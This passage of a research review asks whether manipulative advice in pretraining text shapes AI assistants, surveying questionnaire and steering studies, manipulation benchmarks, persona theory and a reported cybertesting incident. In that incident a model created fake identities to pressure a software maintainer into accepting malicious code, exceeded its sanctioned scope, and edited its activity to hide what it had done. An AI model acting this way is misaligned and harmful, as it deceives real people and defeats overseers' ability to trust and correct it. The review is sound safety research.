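Lulla and colleagues started with people. They recruited 318 participants, of whom 277 completed every task, and tried to predict each person's SD3 scores from questionnaires on empathy, gambling games, moral dilemmas and a task in which participants could gain by lying. For Machiavellianism, the predictions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores among people whose data had not been used to fit the equation. The main predictors were low emotional empathy and a readiness to accept harm for a greater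 good. The final equation did not include the number of lies told for gain. That number did help to predict narcissism, but the narcissism equation did worse on new people than guessing the average. The lying task was a coarse measure, with only three trials per person in which lying brought a gain. Still, if the Machiavellianism scale did not identify which of these people lied for gain, testers have little reason to assume that it will identify which models do.

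In the second half of the study, Lulla and colleagues trained seven models: four from OpenAI, two from Google and Llama 3.3 70B. The Machiavellian training set consisted of the 20 MACH-IV statements and 16 from a similar scale. Each example paired a statement with the Machiavellian answer, either strong agreement or strong disagreement, written in the model's voice. They then tested the models on the SD3 and on versions of the human tasks. The last column below gives the expected result of random answers.

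| | Before training | After Machiavellian training | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3 |
| SD3 psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3 |
| Accepts harm that brings no greater good | 22.3% | 54.0% | 50% |
| Accepts harm that brings a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 50% |
| Lies for gain, out of three | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| Helpful truths told, out of three | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.5 |

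Taken at face value, the results show that 36 short answers made ordinary assistants describe themselves as schemers, accept more harm and lie somewhat more. Lulla and colleagues conclude that pretraining on human text leaves latent dark personas in models, and that a small intervention is enough to activate them.

Three of the changes, including the one in lying, move towards what random answers would produce (see the random column), so they call for some caution. Lulla and colleagues report that the trained models had overfitted to short replies and followed instructions poorly, which may have made their answers more erratic. But noise cannot explain all the changes, because it would not move Machiavellianism to 4.22, or acceptance of harm for a greater good from an even split to 71%.

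Some statements in the SD3 are nearly the same as statements in the training sets. The narcissism training set includes "Compliments embarrass me", for example, and the SD3 has a statement about feeling embarrassed by compliments. Lulla and colleagues stress that no statement appears in both, but Jones and Paulhus built the SD3 from the same older scales, as *Unmasking the Dark Triad* explains. The rise in SD3 scores is therefore weak evidence that the training generalised. The dilemmas and the lying task are better evidence because they have much less in common with the training statements.

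The training also included a system prompt telling the model that it was a research model trained to simulate personality profiles, and that its behaviour should reflect the traits in its earlier answers. Lulla and colleagues added the prompt to stop the models from merely repeating the training replies. It greatly affects how the results can be interpreted, since a model that acts like a schemer after being told to simulate one has followed an instruction.

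The prompt alone cannot have produced the dark traits. Lulla and colleagues trained a second group of models on the same statements with the opposite answers, and their SD3 scores fell below those of the untrained models, so the answers determined which character the models simulated. It is uncertain whether the models would have taken on that character without being told to simulate anyone. A control group trained on the same 36 answers under a neutral prompt would help settle this, but the study has none.

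Models trained on the narcissism or psychopathy statements also scored highest on Machiavellianism, at 3.81 and 3.96. Lulla and colleagues seem to have produced a generally dark persona in each case rather than three separate traits.

The experiment is suggestive but indirect evidence about manipulative advice text. The MACH-IV statements closely resemble the genre, and the model was trained to endorse them, but in the assistant's own voice, as answers about itself. By contrast, a book of advice for ambitious people on flattering their superiors does not describe what an assistant is like.

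### Changing the questionnaire score from inside

If training on manipulative text raised a model's Dark Triad score, its other choices might not change as well. *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) offers some evidence that the two can change separately. Berg and Lulla used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, each with a short label for what seems to activate it. The experimenter can strengthen a feature while the model answers, which is called steering.

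Berg and Lulla chose features in two ways. In the label search, they searched feature labels for words such as "Machiavellian" and took three matches, labelled as threats, narcissism and Machiavellian concepts. For the contrast method, they had the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements, once as a ruthless manipulator and once as a kind and honest person, and took three features whose activity differed most between the two sets of responses. These features had labels concerning manipulation and control, disregard for social expectations, and acting without consequences.

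The study compared both kinds of steering with a plain prompt that told the model it was deeply Machiavellian. The tests included the SD3, moral dilemmas and 12 workplace and everyday situations that the study calls a behavioural task.

| | SD3 (1 to 5) | 12 situations (1 to 5) | Accepts harm, no greater good | Accepts harm, greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
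| Features from label search | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Features from contrast | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

The features from the label search raised the questionnaire score but did not change the model's stated choices in the 12 situations. The features from the contrast raised the scores on both. A model can therefore describe itself in darker terms without changing what it says it would do in concrete situations.

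Berg and Lulla go further and suggest that the features found by label search affect only the model's self-reports. The dilemma results don't fit that reading, because those features raised acceptance of harm about as much as the contrast features did. Steering the contrast features in the opposite direction, which ought to have made the model kinder, also raised acceptance of harm, to 40% and 36%, so almost any interference seems to change the model's answers to the dilemmas.

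In this report's terms, the behavioural task is closer to a self-report measure, since the model never acts on anyone. The model answered each of the 12 situations with a digit from 1 to 5, and the system prompt for every test introduced a personality questionnaire. Four of the situations, including taking credit for a team's work and reporting a colleague's mistake for personal advantage, account for about three quarters of the increase.

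Steering did not affect deception. The model's answers about hiding a car's defect from a buyer and letting a colleague take the blame stayed at 1, the most honest score. In a game where the model advised another player and could profit by lying, its choices were the same in every condition. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception may rely on separate mechanisms, perhaps because safety training has specifically targeted lying.

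There are good reasons to doubt this. The Machiavellian prompt raised the model's average over the 12 situations to 4.83, but its choices in the game stayed the same. For the average to be that high, the two deception answers must each have risen to at least 3, so the model had become willing to describe itself as a deceiver. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs between the game's two options, the model kept recommending the same option. It was apparently ignoring the payoffs, in which case the game did not measure lying.

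The result also depends on what counts as deception. One of the items whose scores rose, from 2.00 to 3.60, was about letting a misunderstanding continue because it was useful. The study classifies this item as exploitation, but under this report's definition of manipulation, it belongs with the example of the seller's agent who praises the boiler and doesn't mention the damp.

The study's effect sizes look enormous. For the 12 situations, contrast steering has a Cohen's $d$ of 10.62, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two averages by the spread within the groups:

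$$d = \frac{2.15 - 1.38}{0.073} \approx 10.6.$$

The effect size $d$ divides the difference between group means by the spread within groups. In a study of people, that spread comes from differences between people. Here each group is five runs of one model on the same questions, with little randomness in how it picks answers, so the runs were nearly identical and the spread is tiny. As the randomness approached zero, $d$ would grow without limit. It reaches 106.89 for the Machiavellian prompt, where the runs barely differed.

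The large $d$ means that the same model would give much the same answers again, but the change may not be large in practical terms, or appear in another model or with 12 other situations. Contrast steering raised the model's Machiavellianism score on the SD3 by 0.56, which is a little less than the standard deviation of 0.65 that Li and colleagues give for people.

### What a score can show about training data

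If a model trained without manipulative advice scored 0.4 lower on the SD3 than one trained with it, this would show at most that filtering changed how the model describes itself. Berg and Lulla produced a change of that size with the label-search features, and the model's answers to the 12 situations did not become any darker.

The questionnaires have a weakness for this purpose because their Machiavellianism statements are themselves manipulative advice. SD3 items include advice to keep information to use against people later and to get important people on one's side. A model trained on many pages of such advice will assign a higher probability to agreeing with these statements, just as it learns to complete any familiar saying. Removing the pages could therefore lower the score without changing how the model treats, for example, a house buyer.

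Equal scores would not rule out an effect of the manipulative text either, because post-training pushes Dark Triad scores towards the bottom of the scale, where two models' scores have little room to differ. The same limits apply to Dark Triad scores after training on documents about exploitation.

The statements are more useful as material for other tests. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned SD3 statements into 192 messages from users who describe something they have done and ask for approval. Four models challenged or corrected the user in 90% of their replies. The exceptions were mostly in mild cases. Qwen3-Next corrected every user who described serious misconduct, but it encouraged 23% of those whose conduct was only questionable. One of these users had told their parents about a brother's and sister's money troubles, and wondered whether it was natural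 that the parents now trusted the user more. Qwen3-Next called this healthy and mature.

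## Tests of manipulative and deceptive choices

Questionnaire scores show how a model describes itself, so to find out how it acts, researchers put it in a situation where manipulation might be advantageous and record what it does.

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, an early test of this kind. Models play text adventure games whose scenes are labelled for deception, manipulation and power-seeking, so researchers can compare the reward a model earns with the harm it does. They need both measures because, if the highest-scoring route through a game includes a betrayal, a skilful player will do more harm than a clumsy one without being any more inclined to betray people. Even with labels, a model that forges a letter in a story about court intrigue may just be playing along, because players are expected to scheme in such a story.

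Later tests moved towards ordinary conversation. DarkBench (2025), for example, tests for sneaking, flattery and tricks that keep a user talking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 study by Google researchers, criticises many benchmarks for still using game-like settings or simulated users. Its experiments used real people, on the grounds that manipulation succeeds only if somebody changes their mind.

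### Cues and changed minds

The Google researchers ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy or how they would split an investment between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, while the others discussed the topic with the model over at least five exchanges.

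In half of these conversations, the model had a covert goal of persuading the participant and an instruction not to deceive. In the other half, it was instructed to use specific manipulative cues. Afterwards, participants gave their views again and had chances to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

The study measures propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is the share of the model's responses that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Efficacy is how often people changed their beliefs or acted, compared with those who only read the cards. As one measure of efficacy, the table gives the share of people initially against the promoted side who ended up on it, calculated from the study's counts.

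| | Read cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The study itself reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For finance, the odds ratio for the model with a covert goal is

$$\frac{0.623/0.377}{0.352/0.648} \approx 3.05,$$

although the share of people who switched was only about 1.8 times as high.

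On public policy, the explicit instruction raised the share of responses with manipulative cues from 8.8% to 30.3% but had no statistically significant effect on how many people switched. It had no significant effect on switching in finance either, where the researchers did not measure cues. In health, the instruction did affect switching, and the model without it did no better than the cards. The health cards were made to look like reviews from a focus group and persuaded people more than the cards on other topics did, which may partly explain why the health results differed.

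People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action on health and public policy, although their beliefs strengthened less. The comparison pooled participants who read cards with those who talked to Gemini, so it is better evidence of how each population responds to this kind of material than of how the model treats them.

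Propensity is the measurement that matters for the claim about training text, and the most relevant figure comes from an appendix. The researchers also generated conversations between Gemini and a simulated participant. In the control condition, where the model was told only to help the person reach a decision, 1.9% of its responses contained manipulative cues. The rate was about twelve times higher, at 22.3%, when the model had a covert goal, and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate.

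An automated judge counted the cues, and its false alarms could account for the whole 1.9%. The judge was right on 94.8% of clear-cut examples, but its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one clean example in twenty. On a harder set of borderline cases, its accuracy was 57.3%. Even with a perfect judge, researchers comparing two models would need about 2,400 independent responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.9% to half that, so a test of ordinary size could easily miss an effect of pretraining text on unprompted manipulation.

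### Rankings that change with the setting

The Google study tested one model, while Zaman and colleagues tested six: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their list of technical identifiers gives GPT-5 for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so those two models may be older than the ones named. The 13,590 scenarios come from six settings, each with its own measure.

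| Setting | What the study measures | What affected it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating one's valuation of a shared resource by more than 10% | The penalty for lying |
| Village Commons | Keeping tokens back from a common pool | How the prompt framed the task |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false claim | The jurors' beliefs beforehand |
| Sales | False or misleading answers to a buyer | How defective the product was |
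| Committee | Rating a favoured candidate above comparable ones | How weak that candidate was |
| Inbox Triage | Hiding emails on a topic the company dislikes | How the prompt framed the task |

Within each setting, Zaman and colleagues varied the prompt from a demand for honesty to explicit permission to mislead. They also varied the incentive and how helpful manipulation would be. They then ranked the models by how often they manipulated when the prompt permitted it, and compared the rankings between each pair of the first five settings. The correlation of 0.055 mentioned earlier is the average over those ten pairs.

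Spearman's rank correlation, the measure they used, depends only on the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks in two settings and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \text{which for six models is } 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{35}.$$

Reversed orders give −1. If the six names were shuffled at random for each setting, the squared differences would sum to 35 on average, which gives a correlation of 0. The average correlation of 0.055 corresponds to a sum of about 33, so the rankings agreed barely more than shuffled ones would.

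If the models had a single underlying willingness to manipulate, their ranking should have stayed much the same from one setting to the next. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable tendency to manipulate. If they are right, a developer who finds that a filtered model manipulates less in sales conversations cannot assume that it will also manipulate less in negotiations.

With only six models, the correlations between rankings are noisy. For two random orderings of six, the correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, so even the most negative pair (Debate and Village Commons, at −0.60) could be chance. The average of the ten pairs is steadier, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 if the orderings are random. The observed average of 0.055 is well within what chance would produce. It is also consistent with a weak general tendency, but hard to reconcile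 with a strong one.

Noise in the measurements would also pull the correlation towards 0. Roughly,

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two rankings, meaning how well each would agree with itself if the researchers ran the setting again. For a true correlation of 0.5 to shrink to 0.055, the square root would have to be 0.11, so a rerun would produce an almost entirely new order. The study does not report reliabilities, and the ranking for Village Commons rests on only 18 games per model. Still, noise on that scale seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

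The settings do not all measure manipulation. The Debate score depends on whether jurors changed their minds, so it measures how effectively a model persuades. In one published debate, GPT-5.5 had to argue that a true statement about Missouri's school segregation laws was false. Its opponent, a Claude model, conceded in its second turn, and the jurors' average belief in the statement fell by 47 percentage points. A persuasive model with a weak opponent would look highly manipulative on this measure. Debate is also in both of the most negative pairs that the study singles out. Without those two, the other eight pairs average about 0.21, although dropping the most negative pairs will always raise an average.

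In Village Commons, a model can score highly by keeping its tokens, which is selfish but need not mislead anyone. In the published example from Bargaining, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 had private valuations of 1 and 80. The first described its valuation as modest and proposed that they state matching numbers to get an even split. The second replied that they should both say 80. The first did so, and the scoring rule recorded a lie, even though the second had suggested the number and knew that the first's real valuation was lower.

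The rankings also come from prompts that permitted manipulation, so they measure how much each model manipulates when allowed to, whereas the causal claim concerns what a model does unasked. Models that differ greatly with permission could still behave similarly without it, or the reverse.

A different priority, such as winning, could still explain the pattern, and the results on incentives are relevant here. Zaman and colleagues name DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.5 as the three models most responsive to incentives in both Bargaining and Committee. With six models, the same three would rank highest in both by chance one time in 20. This is weak evidence that responsiveness to a prize is more stable than the rate of manipulation, but it is one overlap among many comparisons, and each model's sensitivity ranks varied widely across the full set of results.

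A pattern in the causes did carry over between settings. Where models had to distort a fact, as in Sales, Debate and Committee, the results depended mainly on how badly the truth would hurt their case. Where they misled through commitments or actions, as in Bargaining and Village Commons, framing and incentives mattered more. The researchers registered a prediction that Inbox Triage would behave like the second group, and it did.

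They also conclude that merely stating an incentive in a prompt has little effect unless the incentive changes the actual payoffs. The Committee results seem to conflict with this, since the incentive there was also just a sentence in the prompt but had a clear effect.

Models also responded differently to the same request in Inbox Triage. The company hinted in its prompt that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, were unwelcome. Claude almost never hid them, even with permission. On a scale where 1 means hiding every important message on the topic and none on others, Llama's suppression score was 0.72 with permission and still 0.20 with instructions never to let the topic affect its decisions.

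### Pressure over several turns

A single reply gives little room for tactics that depend on building trust first. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn conversations each. GPT-4o played a user who wanted help with matters such as a purchase, a career decision or a personal problem. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including invented facts, false urgency, emotional blackmail and making the user dependent, for a maximum total of 150.

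The four models that averaged above 30 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Excessive flattery and empathy were among the most common strategies. In the 13,000 conversations, no model flatly denied something the user had experienced or refused to back down after the user had pointed out an error. Blurring the issue was more common in early turns, fabrication and false authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail and dependency towards the end, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed much of this.

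However, these scores measure how models behave when prompted toward manipulation, not how often they manipulate unasked. The prompt introduces the model as a "dialogue-guiding AI", gives it a hidden target and a description of the user's vulnerabilities, and forbids it to mention the target. Before each reply, the model must write down which approach it will use next to reach the target. A model that follows these instructions is already close to manipulating the user. The four high scorers were all among the five models with the highest general ability ratings in the comparison, as one would expect if the scores partly reflect skill at carrying out a plan. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored lower, so ability does not fully explain the scores.

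The judge's instructions also raise the scores. The judge is told to treat even one extra sentence of empathy as a possible sign of manipulation and not to give a zero lightly. It also reads the planning notes that the prompt required. Its total scores had a correlation of 0.459 with those of human annotators, after adjustment for each annotator's habits, so either set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Yue and colleagues also report that users resisted less in conversations with higher manipulation scores (a correlation of −0.89). But the same judge rated both in one pass over the same transcript, so one rating could have influenced the other.

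All 36 comparisons between the four high scorers and the other nine models were statistically significant. This looks like the stable ranking that Zaman and colleagues failed to find, but it may be stable only because the CogManip conversations share a prompt format, a simulated user and a judge.

A smaller experiment tested how different instructions affected two of the models. Adding an instruction to respect the user's autonomy lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score for creating dependency by 1.41 points out of 10, while an instruction to pursue a particular outcome raised it by 0.70. For GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted. Two models can therefore differ in how much a prompt changes their behavior as well as in how they behave without it, and an experiment on filtering would need to measure both.

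### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

In July 2026, a model manipulated a real person during a cybersecurity test that was not designed to measure manipulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well several models could solve a challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

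In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project that had no part in the test. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

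This behaviour fits the definition of manipulation better than anything in the experiments above. The model hid who was behind the messages, the maintainer would plainly have objected, and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, though nobody had told it to avoid social engineering either. AISI explains the deception as a by-product of the model's pursuit of a hard task. In some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, but it behaved similarly in runs where it had the instructions it needed. If the model prioritised finishing the task over honesty, that would explain its behaviour without any general disposition to manipulate.

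Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). This isn't a rate of manipulation, because some of the actions did not involve deceiving a person, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. The test conditions also differed from those of the models the public uses.

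In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) investigated whether failures of alignment, meaning failures to act reliably as intended, had contributed. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation and separately asked the model what was in scope. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less prominently.

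So the model could give the right judgement and act against it. A questionnaire about whether fake accounts are acceptable would have recorded only the judgement. The model may not have considered that judgement while it worked, however. During the task it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It may have been mistaken, or it may have adopted whatever conclusion let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

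### Where the behaviour came from

The behavior of every model in these studies reflects its pretraining, its post-training and the prompt. The tests can isolate the prompt's effect because researchers can change the prompt without changing the model. Gemini's rate rose from 1.9% to 22.3% when it was given a covert goal, with no change in its training. But that doesn't explain why the model responded to the goal with appeals to fear and guilt. It might have learned this from advice columns, from political writing in general, or from post-training that rewarded persuasive answers.

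Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. In Bargaining, a heavy penalty for misstatement almost stopped five of the six models from lying but barely affected Llama. Llama was the only one that did not reason before answering, and Zaman and colleagues suggest that it was failing to weigh the penalty. But Llama was also trained on different text and post-trained differently, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Yue and colleagues suggest that post-training or safety constraints may explain GPT-5.4's low scores, but they did not test the model before post-training.

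Even when successive models come from one company, the reasons for differences in their behavior can be disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Neither explanation involves pretraining text. To test its effect, researchers would have to give the same scenarios to models that differ only in their pretraining text, and none of these studies did so.

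## How text about people could shape the assistant's conduct

Even if researchers compared two models that differed only in their pretraining text, they would need to know what kind of difference to look for, because advice written for people could affect an assistant's conduct by at least four routes.

### Four routes

The simplest mechanism is copying. When a user asks how to get a hesitant buyer to commit, the model gives the answer that usually follows such a question in its training text, which may be to invent a second bidder. That advice deceives the buyer rather than the user. If copying is the main mechanism, bad advice should cluster in the topics where the training text contains it, such as negotiation and dating, and training on that text should not make the model more likely to deceive its own users. TRAIT, the questionnaire in which people describe a situation and ask what to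 do, comes close to measuring this kind of copying.

The text could also shape the assistant's character. Advice books, memoirs and novels teach a model to write as many kinds of schemer, and the assistant may come to resemble one of them. Since a character keeps its traits in new settings, the assistant would then probably manipulate people, including its own users, in situations that no advice book covers. Novels could matter as much as advice because a model can also learn a schemer's habits from a convincing villain.

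The text could also change what the model believes about people. Someone who read only negotiating guides might conclude that everyone bluffs and no one minds. A model with that belief would probably overestimate how often people lie, manipulate most where it expects others to do the same, and behave better when it has evidence that the other party is honest. Writing that criticizes manipulation could spread the belief too, because people who read a complaint about sellers inventing bidders also learn that sellers do this. Researchers have tested this possibility by fine-tuning models on documents about exploitation.

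Lastly, the text may only teach a model how to manipulate, which the model doesn't do until an instruction or a goal gives it a reason to. If so, models trained with and without the text should behave alike in ordinary chats and differ when they have such a reason. The jump in Gemini's manipulative cues once it had a covert goal fits this prediction. It also fits the explanation that the text shapes the model's character, since a covert goal could bring out a scheming character.

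### The persona selection model

The route through character has the most developed theory. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which Anthropic published in February, sets out much the same hypothesis about personas as Minder and colleagues. In this account, the personas include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. The idea is older, and Marks and colleagues don't claim it as their own.

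They illustrate what pretraining teaches with a story that a base model helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and his lukewarm reference leaves her with little chance. To continue such a story well, a model has to work out what David wants and what he is hiding from Linda. It therefore learns something about how a schemer thinks from text that has nothing to do with AI.

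The theory predicts that training the Assistant on a response makes it more like the sort of character who would give that response in that situation. This explains why training a model to slip security holes into code makes it hostile in unrelated conversations (an example of emergent misalignment), but not if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. A programmer who adds the holes unasked may well be malicious, while one who adds them on request is following instructions.

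Descriptions can change a model's conduct even without examples to imitate. Researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this.

Other evidence comes from behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When experimenters began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a common goal of dangerous AIs in fiction. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors", as if it were human.

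The evidence closest to manipulation comes from studies of models' internal activity. Researchers have found a direction in this activity that makes a model's behaviour more "evil" when they strengthen it. They can break it down into smaller features, including one for psychological manipulation, and these features respond to pretraining text that illustrates the concept. Another team found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions, which simple classifiers could read from internal activity as accurately in base models as in post-trained ones.

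These findings make it plausible that the Assistant is built from what the model learned from text about people, but none of the studies tested whether removing one kind of character from that text changes the Assistant. Marks and colleagues also warn that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are.

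The rule is also hard to apply to manipulative advice, because different sorts of character could give it. Someone who tells a seller to invent a bidder could be a schemer, or a frank and generous coach who takes the client's side. The rule predicts a more manipulative Assistant in the first case, and perhaps only a more partisan one in the second.

### Is the persona all there is?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a model's agency, meaning its pursuit of goals, lies in the persona. In one extreme view, the underlying model is an alien creature, which they call a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. In the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In the router view, which falls between these, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas.

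A router that switches a model between personas could manipulate people even if none of the personas is manipulative. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems to be losing interest. Each persona would be sincere, but the switching would serve the goal of prolonging the conversation, which none of them has. In another example from the same work, a developer wants a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to lie, or it could learn to switch to a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know.

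If the operating system view is right, cleaning up the model's personas could in principle prevent all of its scheming. On the router view, some scheming would remain, and on the shoggoth view, the cleanup might only make the model better at hiding it.

One experiment counts against the purest form of the operating system view. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue an unfinished message from a user, who was flipping a coin to choose between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. The model gave the coin an 88% probability of landing on the dice problem and a 1% probability of landing on the poisoning. Its base model typically gave the two sides about even chances. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that the Assistant was not writing. Marks and colleagues think many of the views they describe can explain this, including less strict forms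 of the operating system view, and they remain unsure which is right. They expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for agency outside the persona.

### A mixture of personas

If personas do explain most behaviour, the probability that a model performs act $a$ in situation $s$ is a weighted average over personas $p$:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{p} P(p \mid s)\, P(a \mid p, s).$$

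The first factor is a persona's weight in that situation, and the second is how often that persona would perform the act. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on steering models towards chosen personas, uses the same decomposition with an integral in place of the sum. It treats the formula as a description of behaviour, so the model need not have separate parts for choosing a persona and acting it out.

Take an invented model with a schemer persona that has a weight of 10% and manipulates 80% of the time. All its other personas together manipulate 2% of the time. The overall rate is

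$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 0.098.$$

If filtering the pretraining text halves the schemer's weight, the rate falls from 9.8% to 5.9%. But if post-training has already cut that weight to 1%, halving it lowers the rate only from 2.8% to 2.4%.

Some contexts can bring back the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. If a kind of conversation, such as a request for help in an office feud, is eleven times as probable with a schemer as with anyone else, then by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of the schemer persona by eleven. In the unfiltered model, the odds rise from 1:99 to 11:99, which restores the persona's weight to 10%. In the filtered model, they rise from 1:199 to 11:199, a weight of about 5.2%.

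| | Schemer's weight, unfiltered | Schemer's weight, filtered | Manipulation, unfiltered | Manipulation, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 10% | 5% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| After post-training, ordinary chat | 1% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| After post-training, office feud | 10% | 5.2% | 9.8% | 6.1% |

Researchers would need about 26,000 independent responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in ordinary chats, but about 830 in the office feud.

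*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the idea that context revives personas. It trained a model on 8,000 short stories about people. Half had a helpful character who, when told not to do something, started talking about bees. The other half had a dismissive character who talked about crows instead. In ordinary chats, the trained model mostly adopted the helpful character's habit. When a system prompt made it dismissive, it mostly talked about crows. The model had learned both habits, and the persona determined which one appeared.

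Real models have far more than two personas, and nobody can measure the personas' weights directly. A single persona that manipulates 9.8% of the time would produce the same overall rate as the mixture in the example, so only the way the rate changes between contexts could distinguish them. The calculation also assumes that post-training doesn't change the ratio between the two weights. That assumption might fail if training binds the Assistant firmly to one persona.

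### How far the Assistant is from an advice writer

There is a good case that manipulative advice should barely affect the Assistant. The advice is written by humans with rivals and careers, who address strangers about third parties, while the Assistant is an AI talking with one person and trained by its developers to be honest. The internal evidence places the Assistant near helpful professionals, and the training text contains plenty of honest doctors, teachers and librarians it could resemble. If a model can distinguish these characters, there is no obvious reason for the Assistant to pick up manipulative habits from the advice.

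*Story Imprinting* provides the best available evidence that text about people can shape an assistant's conduct, because its stories contained no AIs. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories in which a knowledgeable person advises someone. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the adviser switches to subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

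The model also picked up attitudes that no character stated. In another set of stories, the adviser always gave good advice, but their body language suggested that they liked or disliked spreadsheets. Offered a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, models trained on the stories where the adviser liked spreadsheets chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time, compared with 16% for models trained on the other version. The models differed in the same direction on logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned, so they had acquired something closer to a trait than a copied phrase.

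The model adopted habits more readily from characters who resembled the Assistant, as the sceptic would expect. When helpful and dismissive characters competed, it adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. In preliminary experiments, making the characters AIs did not significantly increase the effect. Resemblance in manner and role mattered, which partly undermines the sceptic's case, because the writer of a courteous negotiation guide is fairly close to the Assistant in both. Both are knowledgeable, polite and eager to help the person they are addressing. A novel's sneering villain is much less like the Assistant, but a toxicity filter is more likely to remove the villain's lines than the guide.

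Prestige may matter too. In stories that were identical except for the name of a university on a mug or sweatshirt, the model adopted habits from characters linked to prestigious universities such as Yale at a rate of 49.6%, compared with 21.7% for less prestigious ones. A manipulative tip from a business school professor might therefore have more influence than the same tip on an anonymous forum, though that is a guess.

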